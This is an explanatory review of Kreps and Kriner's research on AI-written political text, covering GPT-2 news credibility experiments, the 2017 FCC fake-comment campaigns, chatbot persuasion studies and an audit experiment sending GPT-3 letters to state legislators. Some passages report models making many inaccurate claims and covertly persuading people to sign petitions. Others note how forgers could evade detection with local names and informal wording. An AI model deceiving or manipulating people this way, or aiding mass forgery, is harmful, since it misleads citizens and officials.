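# Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner's research on AI threats to democratic representation

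## Why letters to officials matter, and what text-writing AI changes

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner are political scientists at Cornell University who study how software that can easily write convincing political text affects representative government. They are mainly concerned with how citizens tell officials what they want through letters and emails to legislators and comments on proposed regulations. Officials have taken these messages seriously partly because writing them required some effort. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next, removes most of that effort. One person can use such a program to produce thousands of differently worded letters from citizens who do not exist.

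### The authors and their work

Kreps holds a chair in Cornell's Department of Government and directs the university's Tech Policy Institute. She studies how technology, national security and public policy intersect, according to eCornell's *Sarah Kreps*. Kriner is the Clinton Rossiter Professor in American Institutions in the same department, according to the Journal of Democracy's *Doug Kriner* page.

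Kreps began studying the subject early, through OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse, including fake news stories, but it gave some outside researchers access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which Kreps co-authored, lists Cornell as one of four research partners, responsible for studying how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, a secure interface for generating text with the larger versions, or both. This access let Kreps test the models almost as soon as they existed. It also tied her early work to the company whose product she was testing, and Miles Brundage, a co-author on her news-story experiments, worked there.

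The main works, with their authors, are these:

- October 2019: Kreps and the researcher Miles McCain, an appendix to the OpenAI report on how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories.
- November 2020: Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, three experiments with GPT-2 news stories. Kriner was not an author.
- March 2023: Kreps and Kriner, "The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation", a field experiment with letters to state legislators, which they ran in 2020 with GPT-3.
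- October 2023: Kreps and Kriner, "How AI Threatens Democracy", an essay in the Journal of Democracy that extends the argument from representation to accountability and trust.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 work on the same principle. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Grammar, tone and the look of an argument come from patterns in the text its developers trained it on. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to about 1.5 billion. It could continue a news story from an opening sentence, though it often lost coherence. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues still thought it difficult to make such a model produce convincing template messages consistently without a good deal of human oversight. A year later, Kreps and Kriner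 used GPT-3, then the state of the art. After training on a dozen sample letters, it could write new ones on request, arguing a given side of a given issue. Both models are now several generations old, so their abilities are best read as a minimum for what such software can do today.

### The letter as a signal

Kreps and Kriner start from the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued in *Polyarchy* that a key characteristic of democracy is the government's "continuing responsiveness" to the preferences of its citizens, whom it must treat as political equals. For that, he argued, citizens need the chance to form preferences, to express them to each other and to the government, and to have them weighed equally, whatever their content or source. He thought these conditions were necessary but probably not sufficient for democracy, an ideal he believed no large system fully meets. A letter to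 a legislator is one way to express a preference. Forged letters damage both that channel and the equal weighing of preferences, since a sender who invents a thousand names counts a thousand times.

Officials can respond to preferences only if they know them. Congressional offices seldom use polls for policy questions. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study based on interviews with eighteen senior congressional staffers and a survey of 101, reports that staff instead log emails, letters and phone calls in a database and label them by topic and side. Before a vote, they often count the messages on each side. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former New York congressman likewise says that the briefing memos for a coming vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls.

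Staffers know that such a tally is a poor sample of the district, but it helps them gauge how strongly people feel. Someone who barely cares about a bill will not spend an evening writing about it, so a letter shows that its author cared enough to give up the time. Economists and political scientists call this costly signalling. Kreps and Kriner rely on the idea in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a 2023 Brookings commentary. They argue that politicians have long been able to judge how much an issue matters to people from the effort of composing a letter, especially when several constituents make the same points.

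Some evidence suggests that officials do reason this way. Chen, Lee and Marble (2018), in *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages*, surveyed local policymakers across the United States and estimated that a message from 47 constituents online had as much influence as the same message from one constituent in person. In an experiment within the *Heavenly Chorus* survey, staffers imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters on a bill, with either similar or different wording. Similar wording reduced both their likelihood of mentioning the letters to their member of Congress and the significance they gave the letters in their advice by about half a point on a four-point scale. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by almost a full point. Going from 20 to 200 added less than half a point, and that increase was only marginally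 statistically significant.

The question was hypothetical and the sample was small (fewer than one in ten of the staffers contacted took part). Still, the answers suggest that a forger might get most of the effect of a mass letter campaign with only twenty letters that do not resemble one another.

Language models break the link between distinct wording and effort. Email had already made sending letters almost free, and advocacy groups had long given supporters ready-made letters, but staff could recognize these and give them less weight. A letter in its own words still implied that someone had taken the time to write it. Once software can vary the wording effortlessly, staff can no longer infer that from the wording.

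Suppose an office receives 40 genuine letters against a bill and 10 in favour, so staff report that the mail runs four to one against. Then a supporter of the bill has a language model write 60 more, each with its own name, story and phrasing. The tally is now 70 to 40 in favour, and none of the new letters looks like a form letter. Staff who suspect nothing will misread the district. If they suspect forgery but cannot tell which letters are forged, they have to discount the whole pile, and the people who really wrote lose their influence too. Kriner made this second point to The New Republic, saying that officials now have strong incentives to be sceptical of what they learn from email. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) have since set out to study how generative AI changes political attitudes and behaviour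 beyond the persuasive effect of the messages themselves.

One can object that email had already made the volume of letters less informative to officials. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), a survey of state legislators, reports that the volume of lobbying messages had no effect on their response to high-salience issues and a negative effect on low-salience ones. It attributes this to the ease of sending email, which made volume meaningless and led legislators to rely on trust in the sender instead. In *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), Cornell's press release on the legislator study, Kreps similarly remarks that the step from letters to email was arguably bigger than the step from email templates to GPT-3.

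The objection is strong against any claim that the number of emails was a healthy signal until 2020, but weaker against the narrower claim about wording. The congressional staffers still gave extra weight to letters that differed from one another, and language models put that part of the signal at risk.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support by making messages from one source look like the views of many independent citizens. Kreps and Kriner's standard example comes from notice and comment, in which US agencies publish a proposed rule and must consider the public's written views on it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same.

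Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* counted 21.7 million comments filed online between late April and the end of August. About 6% were unique. Seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, or more than 8 million comments. Six of the seven opposed net neutrality rules, but the most common one supported them. Pew's researchers treated two comments as the same if they scored at least 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, so changing a word or two did not make a comment unique.

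Duplicate text revealed the campaigns. Two strangers who share an opinion do not independently write the same paragraph, so a text that appears 800,000 times has a common source. The timing also pointed to coordination, since the FCC received 475,482 comments in a single second on 19 July. But repetition alone does not show that comments were forged. Many people willingly sign letters that campaign groups have drafted, and Pew Research Center cautioned that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing comments in bulk.

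That evidence came from the New York Attorney General's office, which published its findings in May 2021. Investigators concluded that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them. The campaign used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details, which copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that the people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million. These three groups account for nearly all the fake comments. The industry campaign also sent half a million fake letters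 to Congress.

In their Brookings commentary, Kreps and Kriner attribute more than 8 million comments to the campaign against net neutrality and seven million to one student with an automated script, both slightly below the Attorney General's figures. Their total of 21.7 million is Pew's count of online submissions. Their account of the outcome is less convincing. They write that the government "foiled the attempt" because the technology was inadequate and the manipulation easy to spot. Yet the FCC went ahead with the repeal the campaign wanted, and Pew found that only 3% of comments had definitely gone through the commission's check on email addresses. Outside analysts noticed the copying quickly, but proving that the names were false took more than three years and access to internal documents. The repeal does not establish that the comments influenced the commission, and the organisers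 said they hoped only to give its chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

Another error is the claim in Blackwood's press release that natural language models generated the 2017 messages. The comment period closed almost eighteen months before OpenAI announced even GPT-2, and the known methods were copied names, stock paragraphs and a student's script.

The closest thing to machine-varied text in the record is a batch of 86,237 comments that arrived in one second on 24 May. No two were exactly alike. The old free-market policy had worked "supremely well" in one comment and "fabulously smoothly" in another. Somebody had evidently swapped synonyms in and out of a fixed template, which was still recognizable because the same clauses came in the same order. A language model can work without a template and give each letter a different opening, reason and life story.

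It would also defeat the method by which researchers tried to recover the public's real view. Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford Law School, kept only the comments with distinctive wording. By the account in PC Gamer's *Almost everyone who sent the FCC a unique comment last year favored* net neutrality, he found about 800,000 that were both real and unique, and 99.7% of those supported the existing rules. The filter works only as long as original wording is a mark of a real author. (Even in 2017 it threw out everyone who had sincerely signed a form letter, so the 99.7% describes people who wrote their own comments and not the public.)

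Unique text would not have hidden every sign of fraud. Thousands of comments submitted in the same second look suspicious however well they are written, and 57% of the 2017 comments came from temporary or duplicate email addresses. The industry campaign paid roughly 50 cents per fake comment, and much of what it bought was names and addresses, which a language model does not supply. Many congressional offices use contact details to screen out people who live elsewhere, so a forger using a language model would still need a convincing local identity to pass as a constituent.

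### How an audit experiment works

Nobody sent officials varied, machine-written text in the FCC case, so it cannot show whether such text would fool them. To find out, Kreps and Kriner used an audit experiment, in which researchers send officials messages from invented people, randomly vary one feature and compare the replies. Because the assignment is random, a difference in response rates too large to be due to chance must come from that feature. Earlier researchers had varied the sender's name, using Hispanic, Black or Muslim aliases to detect discrimination. Kreps and Kriner instead varied whether a student or GPT-3 wrote the letter.

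Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer a plainly robotic message, so similar response rates would mean that the AI-written letters had passed as human. The rates differed by about two percentage points. Replies are an indirect measure, though, because an office may answer a letter it doubts out of courtesy, or leave a letter unanswered and still count it in its tally of constituents' opinions.

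## Experiments on AI-written news stories

Kreps first tested machine-written text on ordinary readers. Between July and October 2019, she and her colleagues ran the three experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, using news stories written by GPT-2. They recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay, and measured whether readers found a story credible and whether it changed their views on policy. Most readers found the stories credible, but their policy views hardly changed.

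The paper discloses that Brundage worked at OpenAI and that the research team had early access to GPT-2, free of charge and under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds, and the data are public. OpenAI still had a stake in the results because it had decided to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2. The paper reports that readers believed GPT-2's stories, which supported that decision, but also that the larger versions were hardly more believable than the smaller ones, which did not.

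### A New York Times story, continued by GPT-2

The first experiment used a New York Times report from May 2019, in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations warned the United States over its seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The researchers gave the first sentence or two to versions of GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which generated the rest. Each reader saw either the original report or one of the continuations and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible". Between 100 and 125 readers rated each text.

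Kreps and colleagues chose which continuations to show readers. According to their appendix, they rejected stories with bad grammar, obvious factual mistakes or sudden changes of subject, such as one that went from Kim Jong Un to an Easter cake. They reasoned that a propagandist with decent English and some spare time would do the same. Between about 60% and 72% of readers found the smallest model's stories credible, and the larger models' stories were roughly as credible as the Times's.

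Those figures are more surprising given the errors in the selected stories. In one from the smallest model, an ambassador at UN headquarters speaks of North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". In one from the largest, a "Chile-born diplomat" defends the seizure of the Maersk Alabama, which is a different ship. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain report that people could identify errors of grammar and fact and still conclude that a story was authentic.

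The set-up probably made GPT-2's stories more believable. Each one opened with one or two real sentences from the Times, including a United Nations dateline, so readers saw genuine reporting before any generated text. Few of them could have checked the claims about diplomacy that followed.

The comparison between model sizes is less reliable. The researchers tested the three models in separate waves, weeks apart, so readers were not randomly assigned to a model. Picking the best outputs also hides differences in how often the models write nonsense, which matter most to someone running a large campaign.

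### Unedited stories

The third experiment removed the human editor. OpenAI helped generate 300 stories with each of the three models, and a short program deleted stray advertising lines, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last sentences but discarded no stories. The researchers then drew 200 stories per model at random, and about 600 people each read and rated one. On an index that ran up to 10, mean credibility was 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest.

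A fourfold increase in model size therefore raised the average rating by about a quarter of a point. It is hard to judge whether 6.93 is a good score because nobody in this experiment read a story by a human journalist. The appendix also compares the full distributions of ratings. The two larger models have similar distributions, but the smallest model's differs from the middle model's by as much as about 61 percentage points and from the largest model's by as much as about 64. Gaps that large are difficult to reconcile with averages only 0.07 apart, so this comparison deserves little weight.

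### Immigration stories, party and warnings

The second experiment, with 1,506 people, tested whether politics affects what readers believe. The stories were about the caravans of Central American migrants then heading for the US border. The researchers took one story each from HuffPost (left), the Associated Press (centre) and Fox News (right). They had the largest GPT-2 model continue the first sentence of each, then made a third set by putting a warning at the top of the machine-written versions. Each person read one of the nine texts.

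Democrats found the stories less credible overall than Republicans did, were more sceptical of the AI-written ones, and were more willing to lower their credibility rating of a story when it carried a warning. The warning also had more effect on people who read news online at least daily than on those who read it less often. Women were almost 10% more likely than men to still find the story credible after seeing the warning.

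The story people read did not affect their views on how much immigration the country should allow. Republicans strongly favoured a border wall and Democrats strongly opposed it, whichever story they had read and whether or not they believed it.

Several features of the design limit what one can take from the credibility results:

- Only machine-written stories carried a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the same warning would have damaged trust in accurate reporting.
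- The warning said that the article "might contain false or misleading information" and listed doctored images and false attributions before it mentioned AI. A fall in credibility after reading it tells us about warnings in general more than about labels for AI text.
- Republicans made up 28% of the sample, or roughly 47 people per text if they were spread evenly. A percentage from a group that small has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.
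- One machine-written story stood for each political slant. The right-leaning one places a border security document "inside NASA", and the centre one brings in the Ukrainian president for no reason. A low rating might reflect the slant or just the nonsense.

A larger gap is that Kreps and colleagues did not test any fake news written by people. All three experiments concerned North Korea or immigration, and the human-written stories in them were real journalism. Someone planning a disinformation campaign in 2019 was choosing between GPT-2 and a hired writer of fake news. The results support the claim that a machine could produce text that passed as news. GPT-2 was obviously cheaper than a hired writer, but the experiments don't show whether it was better at this than people who already wrote fake news for a living.

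### Believing a story and changing one's mind

Perceived credibility is how believable readers say a text is, while persuasion is a change in what they think about the issue. A reader can believe that several hundred migrants reached Tijuana this week without changing their view of the wall. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a 2025 study of messages that argue for particular policies, makes a similar point about earlier research: people may think better of a message without changing their attitudes.

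In a 2023 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, "Assessing misinformation recall and accuracy perceptions", Kreps and Kriner examined whether people remember false claims about COVID-19 and whether they judge them accurate, which are separate questions from whether the claims change their opinions.

The immigration experiment's null result on opinions proves less than it may seem to. The researchers asked for policy views only after everyone had read a story about the caravans, so the results don't show what people would have thought had they read nothing. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. About 500 people were assigned to each of three groups, which read human text, machine text or machine text with a warning. If opinions on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, a plausible figure, the experiment could reliably detect only differences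 of about five points or more. Most successful political persuasion has a smaller effect than that.

The stories were also not written to persuade. GPT-2 continued news reports without being told to argue for or against immigration, and it could not have reliably followed such an instruction. The 2019 results suggest only that reading one rambling, machine-written news report did not noticeably change people's political views.

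Misinformation can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Kreps and McCain pointed out in their Brookings article that the Russian Internet Research Agency aimed in 2016 to entrench existing attitudes. They added that a flood of noise may lead citizens to stop listening. In a later essay, Kreps and Kriner were more concerned about this than about persuasion.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Newer models can be told to persuade, and they can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest test so far in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and instructed the model to move the person towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after, and the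 researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points. A month after the first study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

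Supplying information was the most effective strategy. A model instructed to provide information and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the person's stated views or background added less than half a point on average. But the extra information was often wrong. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

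A second paper from the same month, by Hause Lin and colleagues in Nature, tested chatbots on real elections. About two months before the 2024 vote, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives different American figures, almost four points for Harris voters and about 2.3 for Trump voters, but both accounts describe modest effects. Science News also reports that the conversations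 seldom changed how Americans planned to vote.

The chatbot results do not overturn the null finding of 2019, because the studies used very different treatments and also measured opinion differently. Readers of a GPT-2 story saw one text, with no stated purpose, and could skim it. Participants in a chatbot study spend several minutes with a program that argues for a position, answers their objections, and can keep adding evidence for as long as they keep typing. Chatbot studies also question the same people before and after the conversation, which detects small changes in opinion that a single question afterwards would miss.

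Conversation is only part of the explanation, though. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than reading its message, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A short text can evidently persuade if somebody instructs a capable model to make it persuasive. The GPT-2 stories made no argument, in addition to not being interactive.

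Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the individual were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are much larger and probably a better guide to whether conversation is more persuasive, but they cover only one country and people who had signed up to take surveys.

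Political behaviour matters for representation as well as lasting attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied behaviour using real petitions in the United Kingdom. The researchers instructed models to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim, and compared these people with others who had discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. If chatbots can persuade people to sign petitions as well as change their opinions, they can affect what officials hear from real citizens, without the use of fake names.

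### The forecast about larger models

Because the differences between their three models were small, Kreps and colleagues predicted that larger models were unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more capable. As a claim about language models' general abilities, this has held up poorly. It was already doubtful when the paper came out in November 2020, since the reference list includes the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-2 could barely keep an ambassador's name consistent from one paragraph to the next, while the models of 2025 could sustain a political argument over several turns.

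The prediction was almost certain to hold for credibility, because scores have little room to rise once readers rate machine-written text about as highly as the New York Times.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of models trained with amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

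The 2020 paper examined model size because that was how the GPT-2 models differed. Later training and instructions turned out to matter more. They also affect who can use the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive reply at each turn, which raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

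### What weakens the effect

The experiments measured all of these effects in people who had agreed to take part. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia, the publisher's press service, cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments.

People who suspect the source is biased are still persuaded, but less so. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT over three rounds. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The share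 who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

A vaguer notice, about bias that AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warning did. People who saw the partisan warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back. The 2019 warnings could not have reduced persuasion, because the GPT-2 stories had not persuaded readers.

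Reaching people is the more basic difficulty. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) start from the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people for their attention. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' own first experiment, with 5,150 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot arguing for a more liberal immigration policy was about as persuasive as a video of a person doing so, both immediately and five weeks later.

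Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to engage, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Traditional methods still reached more people. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them. Forged letters to legislators reach readers more easily because legislative staff are paid to read the mail.

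## The experiment with letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislative offices would answer AI-written mail as readily as human-written mail. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails from invented constituents to more than 7,100 state legislators. About half of the emails used letters written by students, and the rest used letters written by GPT-3. Offices replied to 17.3% of the student-written emails and 15.4% of the GPT-3 emails. Kreps and Kriner took this to mean that legislators found the AI-written letters almost as credible as the human ones. They may well be right, but the comparison may rest on very few different student letters.

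### Writing and sending the letters

The letters covered gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates associated with the Cornell Political Union, a student-run group, wrote letters arguing the right-wing and left-wing positions on each issue. Blackwood reports that Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on 12 letters, one per side on each issue, and then used it to generate 100 letters for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

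"Trained" could mean fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters using new examples, or prompting, in which the user puts a few examples before a request and the parameters stay the same. In their Brookings commentary, Kreps and Kriner do not specify which they used. Prompting seems more likely, because they report asking GPT-3 to "write a right-wing letter on gun control", and twelve letters are very few for fine-tuning. If they used prompting, the method required almost no technical skill.

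They also seem to have sent GPT-3's letters with little editing, since some contained mistakes a proofreader would have caught. In the first news-story experiment, Kreps and her colleagues threw out the incoherent texts. A forger who threw out incoherent letters could probably have gotten a response rate above 15.4%.

Much of the practical detail comes from Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The researchers made up senders by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau. To find a pace that would not look like spam, they phoned about 30 offices in seven states, asked how much email arrived each week, and settled on one email every other day. A program sent the emails, alternating between student and GPT-3 letters. Each legislator received about four and a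 half letters on average, which Kreps and Kriner round up to five.

Neither the Brookings commentary nor Blackwood's press release gives the number of different student letters. If the only student letters were the 12 given to GPT-3, each went out about 1,350 times, while each GPT-3 letter went out 13 or 14 times. The experiment would then compare GPT-3 with only two student letters per issue, and one unusually good or dull student letter could by itself produce a gap between the student and GPT-3 results.

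### The replies

Offices answered roughly 2,800 student letters and 2,500 GPT-3 letters. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is 11% in relative terms. If every letter counts as independent and each group had about 16,200, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 16,200 + 0.154 × 0.846 / 16,200) ≈ 0.0041,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.7 points.

The letters were not really independent. Each legislator received several, but generally of both kinds, so a habit of answering everything or nothing largely cancels out in the comparison. A bigger worry is that the same texts were sent to many legislators. If there were 12 student letters, and reply rates varied between letters on the same issue and side with a standard deviation of two percentage points, this would add a standard error of 2/√12, or about 0.6 points, and widen the confidence interval to roughly 0.5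 to 3.3 points.

Reply rates for the two kinds of letter were virtually identical on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3's letters had a higher reply rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four percentage points lower. With some 2,700 letters of each kind per issue, each difference has a margin of error of about two points. The four-point gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of one or two points on the other three issues.

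The quality of GPT-3's writing does not obviously explain the pattern. Kreps and Kriner report that GPT-3 had particular trouble keeping right-wing letters on gun control consistent, yet gun control is one of the issues without a gap. Staff may not have noticed the lapses, or may have replied anyway.

Kreps also told Gothamist that a couple of states stood out, without naming them. An average state received about 650 letters, so the gap within one state has a margin of error of nearly six points, and a few states would stand out by chance.

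### What a reply can reveal

The gap gives a rough estimate of how often offices recognized AI-written letters. If offices ignored every AI-written letter they recognized and treated the rest like student letters, they would have recognized about 11% of them (the 1.9-point gap divided by the 17.3% reply rate for student letters). On the three issues with four-point gaps, the figure would be about 23%, assuming student letters on those issues got replies at the average rate.

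If offices instead answered recognized fakes half as often as other letters, they must have recognized 22% of the fakes overall. If they answered recognized fakes just as often as other letters, the gap in response rates can't show how many they recognized.

At least one office answered a letter it had doubts about. In one GPT-3 letter to a conservative legislator, the sender was named Rebecca Johnson but claimed to be a single father with a daughter. The legislator replied in support of the letter's view on guns, asked whether the sender's name was really Rebecca and requested a face-to-face meeting. Measured by replies, the letter was a success for GPT-3. Kreps and Kriner cite the mismatch as an example of the model's errors, but they drew the senders' names from lists, so their own software may have put "Rebecca" into a letter that GPT-3 had written in a father's voice.

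Another reply is better evidence that a letter passed as real. GPT-3 wrote the letter in the voice of a 15-year-old girl whose friend had become pregnant and had an abortion. The legislator greeted "Margaret" personally and thanked her for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care. Someone had evidently read the letter and responded to its contents, which a standard acknowledgement would not show.

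Automatic acknowledgements could hide a larger relative gap, because they go to every sender. They were clearly not universal among American state legislators in 2020, since more than 80% of the letters got no reply at all. By contrast, a writer for PoliticsHome guesses that nearly all emails to British MPs now get a holding reply. But if seven percentage points of each reply rate had been automatic, the rate of other replies would have been 10.3% for student letters and 8.4% for GPT-3's, a relative drop of 18% instead of 11%.

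A lack of reply is just as hard to interpret. Staff may have suspected a forgery, been busy, or answered only people with an address in the district. The student letters also came from invented constituents, so an office that checked addresses would have rejected them and the AI letters equally. The only intended difference between the two kinds was who composed the text. Kreps and Kriner did not include letters from real constituents, which might have drawn many more replies. They also did not send any deliberately robotic letters, which would have tested their premise that a busy office ignores such mail.

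A sincere reply does not show that the letters changed a legislator's view of the district or a vote. Each office received a handful of letters on several issues, with left-wing and right-wing positions assigned at random, which is not much like a campaign. A more direct test would send some offices a one-sided batch of letters and then ask them what their constituents think. Surveys can measure such beliefs. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional staffers for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions.

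An office may also answer an email but give it little weight. Neblo (2025) warned in written testimony to the House of Representatives that messages sent through low-effort digital channels can seem less authentic or less important to staff.

### What legislators noticed

After the experiment, several legislators told Kreps and Kriner what had made them suspicious. Some disregarded emails from senders who did not say they were local. Others represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. According to The New Republic, one legislator from a less affluent district said that his constituents "write like they talk" and that he had flagged the more formal letters as spam or as coming from elsewhere. Kreps found it heartening that many legislators knew their constituents' voices so well.

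Their comments are weak evidence that they could spot AI. These legislators chose to write in, and they already knew that a machine had written some of the letters. Nobody asked them to pick out GPT-3's letters from a mixed set. Most of their clues would also have exposed the student letters, which came from undergraduates at an elite university and also had fictitious senders. An office could therefore be good at recognizing letters from outsiders but unable to tell a student's letter from GPT-3's.

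A forger could remove several of these clues. John Kaehny, who directs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that someone could take names from a voter or marketing database. The forger could also add one line of instructions asking the model to mention the right town and write less formally. According to Blackwood, Kreps and Kriner think members of Congress would find local clues harder to use because they represent far more people.

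### Conflicts between the published accounts

Kreps and Kriner have described the results inconsistently. Their October 2023 essay says that reply rates for AI-written emails were lower on three issues "but only by 2 percent, on average". The Brookings commentary puts the gap on those issues at about 4 points and the overall gap at 2. The commentary must be closer to the truth, because if the letters were spread evenly over the six issues, gaps of 4 points on three issues and about zero on the others would average 2, while gaps of 2 points on three issues would average only 1.

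The essay also gives the number of emails as about 35,000 instead of 32,398. The commentary introduces the experiment as a test of emails to members of Congress, but every recipient was a state legislator.

Sources also disagree about which of two sample letters against gun control GPT-3 wrote. One letter opens by hoping that "this letter finds you well" and goes on to the pandemic and social unrest. The other complains about a television interview with the co-founder of "Students for Safer Schools". The Brookings commentary attributes the pandemic letter to GPT-3 and the interview letter to a student. An article in The New Republic by a Cornell colleague of Kreps and Kriner reverses the labels.

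The New Republic may have the labels right, although the commentary would normally be the better authority because Kreps and Kriner wrote it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text from before the pandemic, so the model would almost certainly not have mentioned COVID-19 unless the student letters in its prompt did. The interview letter also makes the odd claim that current gun control laws naturally "allow active shooters to commit mass murder in schools", which reads like a lapse in coherence by GPT-3. In either case, somebody who knew about the experiment mixed up the two letters, and nothing in the text made the mistake obvious.

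Some summaries of the experiment go well beyond its data. The New Republic concluded that it "proves" it is now virtually impossible to separate fake from heartfelt sentiment. Kreps wrote in her May 2023 slides, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, that people "cannot discern the difference" between human and AI-generated content across all text types, although her own experiment with legislators had found a small but statistically significant difference.

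### The ethics of deceiving legislators

The legislators had not agreed to take part. One of them, Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee of the West Virginia House of Delegates, complained to the conservative radio host Erick Erickson. In a September 2023 column that The Inter-Mountain (2023) also carried, Erickson called Linville and his colleagues "victims" of the study. He wrote that many state legislators have little or no staff and that they had spent time on constituents who did not exist. Linville said he had questions about the fake constituents and could not get an answer from Kreps.

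Erickson wrongly writes that AI generated all of the letters and that students copied some out by hand. Students composed about half, and all of the letters went by email. The complaint about wasted time does not depend on those details.

Gothamist reports that the university gave the experiment's design an extra ethics review because it involved deception. According to The New Republic, all the legislators received an explanation afterwards, while Gothamist mentions only that the researchers contacted some of them.

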